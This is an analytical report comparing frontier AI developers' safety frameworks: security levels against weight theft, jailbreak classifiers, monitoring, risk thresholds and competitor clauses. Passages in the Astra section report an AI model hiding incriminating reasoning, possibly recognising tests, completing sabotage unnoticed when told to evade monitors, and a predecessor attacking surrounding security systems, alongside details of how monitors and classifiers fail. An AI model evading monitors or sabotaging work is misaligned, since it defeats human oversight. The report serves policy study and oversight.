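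Google accepts SL2+ for weapons because the people who would gain most from the model's help have few resources and probably couldn't carry out a serious theft. But the thief and the user needn't be the same person. A capable group could steal the weights and publish them, and any novice could then use them without safeguards. SL2+ partly addresses this risk because it is meant to stop well-funded criminals, but a state agency could also steal the model and leak it.

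For models that accelerate AI research, Google recommends only SL3 because it expects the speed-up to come from combining models with a company's tools and working methods, so a thief who had only the weights would gain less. Once a model can fully automate the research, someone with enough computing power could use a stolen copy to quickly develop far more powerful models. Google recommends SL4 for that case even if it substantially hinders innovation, but thinks SL4 will achieve little unless the whole field adopts it.

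Anthropic's promises fall further short of its recommendations. It thinks preventing a catastrophe from novel weapons would probably require security around SL4, the level designed to counter routine state attacks. But it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which was not designed to stop a state that specifically targets the company. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and a determined state could still steal its model weights. At the threshold for automated research, it promises ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, but sets no deadline or required security level for those defences.

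For known weapons, by contrast, Anthropic asks less of the industry than of itself. It asks the industry for precautions against opportunistic theft, which are roughly what its own older ASL-2 standard provided.

At its High level, OpenAI requires encryption, separated networks, multi-factor login, need-to-know access, approval from several people for changes to critical infrastructure, 24-hour monitoring, and independent audits. Most of this is good practice at any large technology company. OpenAI says it wants to protect against external and internal adversaries, but it doesn't say how strong an adversary the controls should withstand.

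### ASL-3 since May 2025

Anthropic has used the ASL-3 safeguards since it released Claude Opus 4. The security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is meant to protect against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically or about ten other groups with similar resources.

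Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders (people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights) from the threats the standard must protect against. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard to one it could meet.

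The company expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security at this level. When it activated ASL-3, it also described a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because model weights are very large files, such a limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for instance, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy a terabyte.

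The main deployment defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Vetted customers with legitimate work can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, runs its own test attacks, and collects intelligence on how people try to misuse the model. To meet the standard, it had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it would find and fix any breach quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk.

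Anthropic published test results for a prototype of the classifiers in early 2025. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86 percent succeeded against the model alone and 4.4 percent against the model with classifiers. The classifiers caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7 percent. The version in use today may do better or worse.

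If each attempt has an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who needed ten dangerous answers would make about 230 attempts on average, which gives the monitoring system many chances to detect the attack. The bigger danger is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any question. Anthropic offers its bounties mainly for finding these.

How much protection several layers of defence give depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets through. If they all miss the same attacks, because one disguise works against all three, 1 in 10 gets through. Anthropic asks for layers that catch what earlier ones missed, but publishing each layer's average miss rate wouldn't show how often they all fail together.

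Anthropic doubted that a model with public weights could pass the attack tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats misuse of a hosted model as relatively low-stakes, because small incidents would probably come to light before large ones and the company could withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for a contagious pathogen, because the first incident involving a pathogen might be a large one.

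### What OpenAI required for Astra

OpenAI's two levels differ most in when safeguards are required. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, whereas a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Version 2 of the framework does not specify a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified one, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

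The update was still a plan on 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. The company had stopped only some of its work. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it paused any Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls. It then delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, while smaller runs and tests continued.

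On a strict reading of version 2, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had a standard. OpenAI could answer that it specified the necessary controls as it went along and allowed only work that met them. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but OpenAI described its controls publicly without a clear test they had to pass, so outsiders can't tell how good the controls had to be before work resumed.

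The table shows the safeguards that OpenAI has described.

| Stage | Safeguards for Astra |
|---|---|
| Training and testing | Isolated environments, limited network and tool access, encrypted weights, monitoring whenever the model uses tools |
| Use by employees | Alignment tests that a version must pass first, then a period of restricted use |
| General release | More reliable refusals, classifiers, stricter limits for higher-risk accounts, monitoring whenever the model uses tools |
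| Advanced cyber work | A small group of testers first, then wider access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue |

Of the safeguards with published costs, monitoring is the most expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that begins with simple detectors, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step). The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

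OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour, which is far less than the 29 hours Astra needed for its first browser attack but long enough to copy a password or delete a database.

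The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers. That is about a sixth of the total (20 units of every 120), not a fifth, as Constantin said. OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way. In August, it required the system for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. At release, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "significant compute cost".

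Before release, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk from both malicious users and the model itself. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In similar tests for the system card, OpenAI wrote half of the attacks with a model that it hadn't used to train Astra's defences, so the improvement doesn't come only from recognising familiar attacks. These tests left out the classifiers, which should stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

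To test Astra's own behaviour, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This correction was sensible, particularly because Astra may recognise when it is being tested.

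The monitoring meant to catch such failures has also become weaker. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in it. When told to evade the company's internal monitors, Astra sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw fewer violations from Astra in its ordinary tests, so the model's better behaviour may make up for the weaker monitoring. But good behaviour and monitoring no longer provide independent protection if a badly behaved Astra could also hide what it does.

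Safeguards also inconvenience customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a false alarm in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may require the user to review the action, while a task that another company's software has started through OpenAI's interface stops. These stops could be a serious nuisance in long automated jobs, which may run with nobody watching.

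### Lists, outcomes and arguments

A developer can specify a required safeguard as a list of controls, a result the controls must achieve, or an argument the developer must be able to make. Anthropic has used all three. Its first policy listed detailed measures for ASL-3, the October 2024 version set standards for what the measures should achieve, and the current version mostly calls for strong arguments that catastrophic harm is unlikely.

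| Form | Example | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | OpenAI's security controls for High | Whether each control exists, if an auditor reports on it | Whether the controls would stop a capable attacker |
| Outcome | ASL-3's demand that attackers can't consistently get dangerous help | Whether the public product resists attack | Whether the weights are safe, since a theft may go unnoticed |
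| Argument | Anthropic's current recommendations | Whether the published reasoning holds together | Evidence that the company withholds |

Anthropic stopped using lists of required safeguards for future levels because it found them too rigid. Attackers change their methods, and a measure that seemed essential two years ago may now waste money that could buy something better. A company can also satisfy a list by installing every required control, even if it installs them badly.

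Written thresholds are supposed to let teams plan safeguards early. Google, however, says it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level, and this flexibility makes it harder for its teams to prepare.

Anthropic also acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks independent third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough. For now, its policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic says it wants to make such reviews normal practice, but until then its own executives usually judge the argument.

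OpenAI combines the approaches in its misuse safeguards. It can argue that users can't draw out the dangerous ability, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For each claim, it suggests safeguards and metrics for them, such as how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak or how many accounts a banned user could open undetected. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the general direction but says it's very unclear how much assurance would be enough. That criticism is fair, because OpenAI doesn't specify what results it requires on those metrics.

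Adding those figures would help most with deployment safeguards. Outsiders can attack a public product and compare the results with the company's target, whatever mixture of safeguards it uses. Testing security the same way would mean trying to steal the model's weights, so for security the better public standard is probably a list of safeguards that an independent auditor can inspect, even if the list needs frequent revision.

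## When the remaining risk counts as acceptable

No set of safeguards stops every attack, so a developer has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough to go ahead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe that threshold in words, without a number.

| Developer | Standard | Who makes the judgement | What an outsider could use to dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | A safeguard that fails in public |
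| Google | The remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" | The "appropriate governance function" | A safeguard that fails in public |
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A hole in the published argument |

OpenAI's advisory group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Even if an outsider showed that one safeguard worked badly, the group could still conclude that the others were enough.

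Google's standard is the hardest to dispute. The company treats any model below all of its capability levels as acceptable. For a model that reaches one, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what comparable public models can do, and how often people have misused such models. It also applies "proportionality", meaning that safeguards should fit the expected impact of the risk and balance "safety with innovation". Whether a remaining risk is acceptable could therefore depend on how much innovation would be lost by removing it. To prove Google wrong, a critic would have to know both the size of the risk and how much Google valued the lost innovation.

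Anthropic's standard is easier to criticize because it requires an argument, in which critics can find mistakes. For known biological and chemical weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry, and it expects but doesn't guarantee that it will meet the standard itself for known weapons and misaligned systems. For its own decisions, Anthropic uses a looser test, promising to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

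At all three companies, then, employees who can see the evidence are best placed to show that a standard had not been met. Even a disaster wouldn't prove it, since a company that accepted a 1 percent chance of one might have been unlucky. Years without a disaster prove even less, because if the true chance were 5 percent a year, three years would still pass without one 86 percent of the time.

### Absolute and marginal risk

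A developer can measure the remaining risk in two ways. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the developer's model, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the harm the model adds to what people could already do with other companies' models.

Suppose companies A and B each have a poorly safeguarded model that can help novices make a pathogen.

| Models available | Expected added deaths a year |
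|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A's | 1,000 |
| Only B's | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,020 |

The total barely rises when the second model appears because an attacker needs only one of them. If the limit is 100 added deaths a year, as in the earlier worked example, A's model is at ten times the limit in absolute terms. But once B's model is available, A's adds only 20 deaths, well under the limit. B can truthfully say the same about its own model, and neither company takes responsibility for the other 980 deaths.

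Neither company can fix the problem alone. If A withdraws its model, 1,000 expected deaths remain, but if both companies add safeguards that prevent 95 percent of the harm, the total falls to 51. Marginal risk correctly measures what A would achieve by stopping alone today, but it is of little use for judging whether the situation is acceptable.

It also creates a bad incentive. The first company to release such a model is responsible for all 1,000 deaths and needs strong safeguards, while the second needs almost none. Once the second model is out, the first company can relax its safeguards too. If everyone followed this rule, safeguards across the industry would tend to fall to the level of the most careless developer.

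### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's competitor clause, from April 2025, tries to prevent that slide. It applies if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only under these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
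- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI keep its own safeguards above the rival's level. Two companies that both followed this rule couldn't keep undercutting each other's safeguards, since each would have to stay above the other's level. It's less clear what counts as a meaningful increase. In the example, A's release causes 20 more deaths but raises the total by only 2 percent.

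OpenAI could avoid these conditions. Its advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards as sufficient because of what rivals offered, without invoking the clause or announcing anything.

Google attaches fewer conditions. If another company's public model has reached the same misuse level with less effective safeguards, Google may count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. It doesn't promise to verify this to any particular standard or to tell the public. Google may also accept a security level below its own recommendation if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Read literally, that would allow weak security for a very dangerous model if other developers' security were equally weak.

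Google doesn't consider its rivals when it judges deployment safeguards for automated AI research and misalignment. This is sensible, because another company's careless use of a misaligned model doesn't make Google's own model safer to use.

Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, contains the company's competitor commitments. In that appendix, "highly capable" means past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

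| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
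| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

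These scenarios leave out the most dangerous case. Suppose three other companies have models that can automate AI research, and two of them have excellent safeguards while the third has none. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and one competitor is careless.

The two promises to delay also don't cover a model that helps people make weapons but can't automate research. For such a model, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. If the company relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even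 if its marginal risk is small. In the example, Anthropic would publish the 1,000 as well as the 20, which is an improvement on publishing only the 20.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment and divided the policy into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and what it recommends for the whole industry.

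The old promise always had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the AI policy research group GovAI. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

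| | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Strong safeguards, which Anthropic might weaken if a rival lacked equivalent ones | Existing safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Stop training or deployment, unless the escape clause applies | Delay in the first two scenarios of Appendix A |
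| Security against state attackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the industry |
| Automated AI research | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | A recommendation that developers make a strong argument |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals |

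Anthropic weakened its promise to build stronger safeguards later, but Williams and Freund point out that the change left existing ones, including ASL-3, in place.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It said that the world could become less safe if it alone stopped, and that the old policy discouraged honesty. Its staff had a strong reason to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could force the company to pause. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. Williams and Freund report that he called the move away from implied promises to pause its biggest change, and that he argued the highest levels of security aren't currently achievable.

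The Roadmap is meant to replace some of the pressure that the old promise created. Its goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal only because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. The work is useful, but Anthropic set the goal itself and also judged whether it had met it.

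In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. The company called the changes in that version mostly clarifications. The addition leaves a pause possible in those cases but commits Anthropic only to considering one.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's case for the change has five steps:

1. What matters to the public is the total risk from all developers, and no single developer controls it.
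2. If one developer stopped to build safeguards, others would carry on with weaker ones.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. That loss could do more harm than stopping would prevent.
5. A developer should therefore promise on its own only what it can achieve whatever its rivals do, and should push for the rest across the industry.

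The example of companies A and B shows why the first step is hard to dispute. The second step is a prediction, and Anthropic wrote in February and again in July that the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The third step depends a lot on how long the developer stops. A company that pauses for two months keeps its staff, its computers and its strongest model, and can continue safety research. After a two-year pause, it might have little influence left. The argument is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one. The old promise could have led to either kind of pause.

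Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Continuing reduces the total risk only if

harm prevented by staying at the frontier > harm the company's models add + harm from making rivals go faster.

Suppose a company's models add 20 expected deaths a year and its safety work prevents 100. If its progress also leads rivals to add 50, continuing is better, because it prevents 100 deaths and causes 70. If rivals add 90 instead, continuing causes 110 deaths and stopping is better. Nobody can measure the deaths added by the company's models or by its effect on rivals with anything like that precision, so a company that wants to continue can usually find estimates that support it.

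The harm done by speeding up competitors is also easy to leave out. Anthropic's list of what it must discuss when it relies on marginal risk omits this harm, though it includes the benefits of advancing frontier capabilities.

Even if the first four steps are right, the fifth goes further than necessary. A company could promise to pause for a fixed time, which would limit how far it fell behind. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would burden a company little, such as setting minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's safety goals, or requiring board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level.

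They also argue that a company that blames collective action should push harder for regulation, since rules for everyone are the obvious solution. By their account, Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded outside evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI also wants international standards, partly to solve collective-action problems.

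### Whether it rewards a race

A natural objection is that a company worried about a race shouldn't take part in one. Under Appendix A, Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead, so it can go faster once a rival catches up. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would have this duty as long as they stayed close together.

Critics also say that Anthropic helped create the pressure it now cites. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that some argued it had pushed the industry closer to AI systems that build their own successors.

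Amodei replies that Anthropic is pursuing what he calls a "Race to the Top", not trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The idea is that the company shows a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then leads others to copy it. He asks new employees who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

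This is a believable account of how safety practices spread, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei concedes that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* uses both concessions to argue that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. That is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Zvi believes they are.

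Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. The record can show those sacrifices, but the two sides disagree about how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, which the record can't show.

### Whether anyone can verify a lead

Anthropic's first promise to delay depends on "clear evidence" about what competitors will soon develop. Companies keep their strongest models private for months, so such evidence will often be missing. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

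The problem is that under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't show that it has a lead. Under version 2.2, by contrast, doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold led to stronger safeguards. A stricter rule would require a delay unless Anthropic had good evidence that a rival was close. This might sometimes cause needless delays, but it would give Anthropic an incentive to find out what its rivals were doing.

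OpenAI requires itself to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker before relaxing its own. This is the better default, because OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if there is doubt. Confirmation would still be difficult. OpenAI can test how easily a rival's public product can be made to give dangerous help, but it can't inspect the rival's security or internal monitoring.

Anthropic hopes developers will make their safety work more visible so they can respond to each other. This would help more in the second scenario than in the first, because a company has good reason to publicize its safeguards but little reason to reveal how close it is to a breakthrough.

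### Whether the old promise ever constrained Anthropic

A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the developer. Anthropic dropped its promise before it reached that point, which suggests to some critics that the company would never have kept it. Williams and Freund partly agree. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they say Anthropic let people believe the commitment was more binding than the escape clause made it.

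The old policy did have an effect. Anthropic considers the pressure the policy created one of its successes, and the company had the ASL-3 safeguards ready for the first model that needed them. The promise seems to have worked where Anthropic could meet the requirement by spending money and effort, but it failed as a commitment to stop when those might not be enough, which is the case the public had most reason to care about.

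Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

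They are right to prefer honesty to an empty promise, but Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead, so it still has a reason to understate that risk. The change also removes a useful warning. Anyone could have understood what it meant if Anthropic publicly broke a promise to stop, while a Risk Report in which the company admits to high risk and then defends the release is much easier to ignore. Williams and Freund make the same point about the reports, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. The Future of Life Institute's July finding that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause is consistent with that worry, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's change caused the others.

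Amodei has since written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, though he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This condition for stopping is much harder to meet than the old one, which could have stopped work on a single model whose safeguards weren't ready. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

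There is now a little evidence about what a developer gives up by slowing down alone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei called the six-week delay proactive, and Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. More than 100 additional employees are moving from building models to safety and security work.

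Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't regard a short delay as ruinous, even at a company under heavy pressure to grow. The rise doesn't refute the collective action argument, which was always strongest against a long pause, but it makes it harder to defend a policy that promises no delay at all when a careless rival is close behind.

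## Why the higher levels are hard to define in advance

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it had built a model at the level below. For example, the ASL-4 tests would be ready by the time it had an ASL-3 model. This would have made it harder for the company to set the next threshold to suit a model it had already built and wanted to sell.

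Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 31 March 2025, and instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, so Anthropic was still describing higher levels, but it no longer had a deadline for doing so. The ASL-4 tests would have been due at about the time Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, 52 days after the policy changed.

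Anthropic said the higher levels were hard to define in advance because dangerous abilities don't come in groups. The revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made since 2023 suggest several other reasons, some much better than others.

### Harm without a precedent

A developer can work backwards from an attack with a known pathogen because people understand the steps, but it can't easily do the same for a harm that has never happened.

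One example is autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain the resources it needs and keep running without human help. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, this ability automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, from October 2024, the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it had since concluded that the ability, at the levels it first considered, didn't require ASL-3.

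Anthropic apparently started from an alarming ability without a clear account of the harm it could cause. A model that copies itself to a rented server is worrying, but the number of people it would hurt depends on what it does next, and nobody had a real case to reason from.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also withdrew or downgraded their early autonomy levels within two years. OpenAI graded model autonomy as one of four main categories in the December 2023 beta of its framework, but by April 2025 it had moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its Research Categories, which have no levels. Google DeepMind (2024) included autonomy among its original domains, but version 3.1 of its framework has no threshold by that name.

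That doesn't prove they were right to retreat. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents did serious damage by acting on their own, and OpenAI had no High or Critical level for autonomy. An autonomy level might not have helped, though, since the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons has also been hard to define. The company rewrote it in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its framework, three months after publishing the previous wording.

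| | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly" helps | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
| Attacker | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| Task | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design, test, formulate and spread a new agent |
| Damage | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
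| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

The older wording defined the harm as something much worse than any recent catastrophe, which gave testers nothing to measure against. The newer wording sets the minimum harm at the level of COVID-19 and depends on whether a model can do a particular specialist's job. Testers can at least ask some of the few people who do that job now.

The new threshold is stricter for some models and looser for others. Suppose a model greatly speeds up an expert-backed team's work on a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, but can't replace the team's leading specialist. That model would cross the old threshold but probably not the new one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only in designing an agent about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

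Anthropic says the revision better matches the threat it is concerned about. That seems right, but it also means that, by the company's own later account, its threshold for one of the worst imaginable harms was in the wrong place for three months. Only its threshold for automated AI research has changed more often, and that threshold also concerns something without precedent.

### Tests that go out of date

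Anthropic's first policy described abilities and also specified some of the tests for them. For autonomy, it named placeholder tasks for work that takes an expert two to eight hours. When the company tested for autonomy in 2024, it replaced those tasks with others that it considered a better measure of the same ability. The policy was ambiguous about whether the change required a formal amendment, and Anthropic listed it among the cases where it had not fully followed the policy as written.

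In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic stopped fixing the tests in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that a test written early might miss a new danger or signal danger too soon, and that the most accurate tests changed so often that board approval beforehand was impractical. It also removed a rule that testers should spend 1 percent of compute on elicitation.

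OpenAI had a similar problem with the exploit-writing test on which Astra scored 100 percent. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a perfect score on that test, it would have had to classify Astra as Critical based on a result it didn't trust.

This is a strong reason not to fix tests years ahead. It is only a weak reason to leave the threshold undefined, because a developer can describe the ability early and choose the tests later. For example, the description "tasks that take an expert two to eight hours" still meant the same thing after Anthropic changed the tasks.

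A company that chooses its tests late could see a model's scores and then decide which tests matter. It could prevent this by publishing the tests and pass marks shortly before it runs them, much as the researchers in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices registered their plan in advance. The tests would still be current, and the company couldn't adjust the pass marks to suit the results.

### Abilities that arrive separately

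An ASL originally described a whole model as well as the safeguards around it. This works well if models become dangerous in biology, hacking and autonomy at about the same time. In version 2.0, Anthropic limited the term to safeguards so it could match them to particular abilities.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but treated it only as High in biology, which shows how uneven progress can be. With one scale for the whole model, OpenAI would have had to choose between biological safeguards that were stricter than necessary and cyber safeguards that were too weak.

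Anthropic cited this unevenness when it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It called the promise an unnecessary complication because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That is a good reason to stop grouping thresholds, but Anthropic could still have kept a deadline for each danger. For example, it could have promised to define the next biological threshold before any model reached the current one.

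Anthropic's replacement promise is weaker because the review happens when the company upgrades its safeguards. By then, the company will often have a model that has reached the current threshold, or that it can't show is below that threshold. The people writing the next threshold will know roughly what that model can do.

Relevant abilities may also change suddenly with scale, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its misalignment analysis. Sudden changes make it harder to decide where the next threshold should be, but they also make it more useful to have one, because a single jump could take a model past one threshold and beyond another that nobody has written yet.

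### Safeguards that nobody has built

A level consists of a threshold and its safeguards, and a developer may be able to describe the threshold but not the safeguards. For ASL-3, Anthropic could describe both. In October 2024, seven months before it activated the level, it published a non-binding plan with four layers of protection against misuse and 17 groups of security measures. The security measures included requiring several people to approve access to model weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Most of the plan was difficult and expensive to carry out, but it relied on methods that other companies already used or that Anthropic could build fairly quickly.

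Anthropic can't yet list the security measures it would require for a model that automates AI research, because it is still trying to invent them. By April 2026, it had launched the "moonshot" security research it had promised for that level and replaced the goal of starting the projects with more detailed goals for the work.

Anthropic said it stopped listing controls for future levels in version 3.0 because the lists were "overly rigid". That is a fair criticism of existing lists, but the more basic problem at the highest levels is that nobody knows which controls to list.

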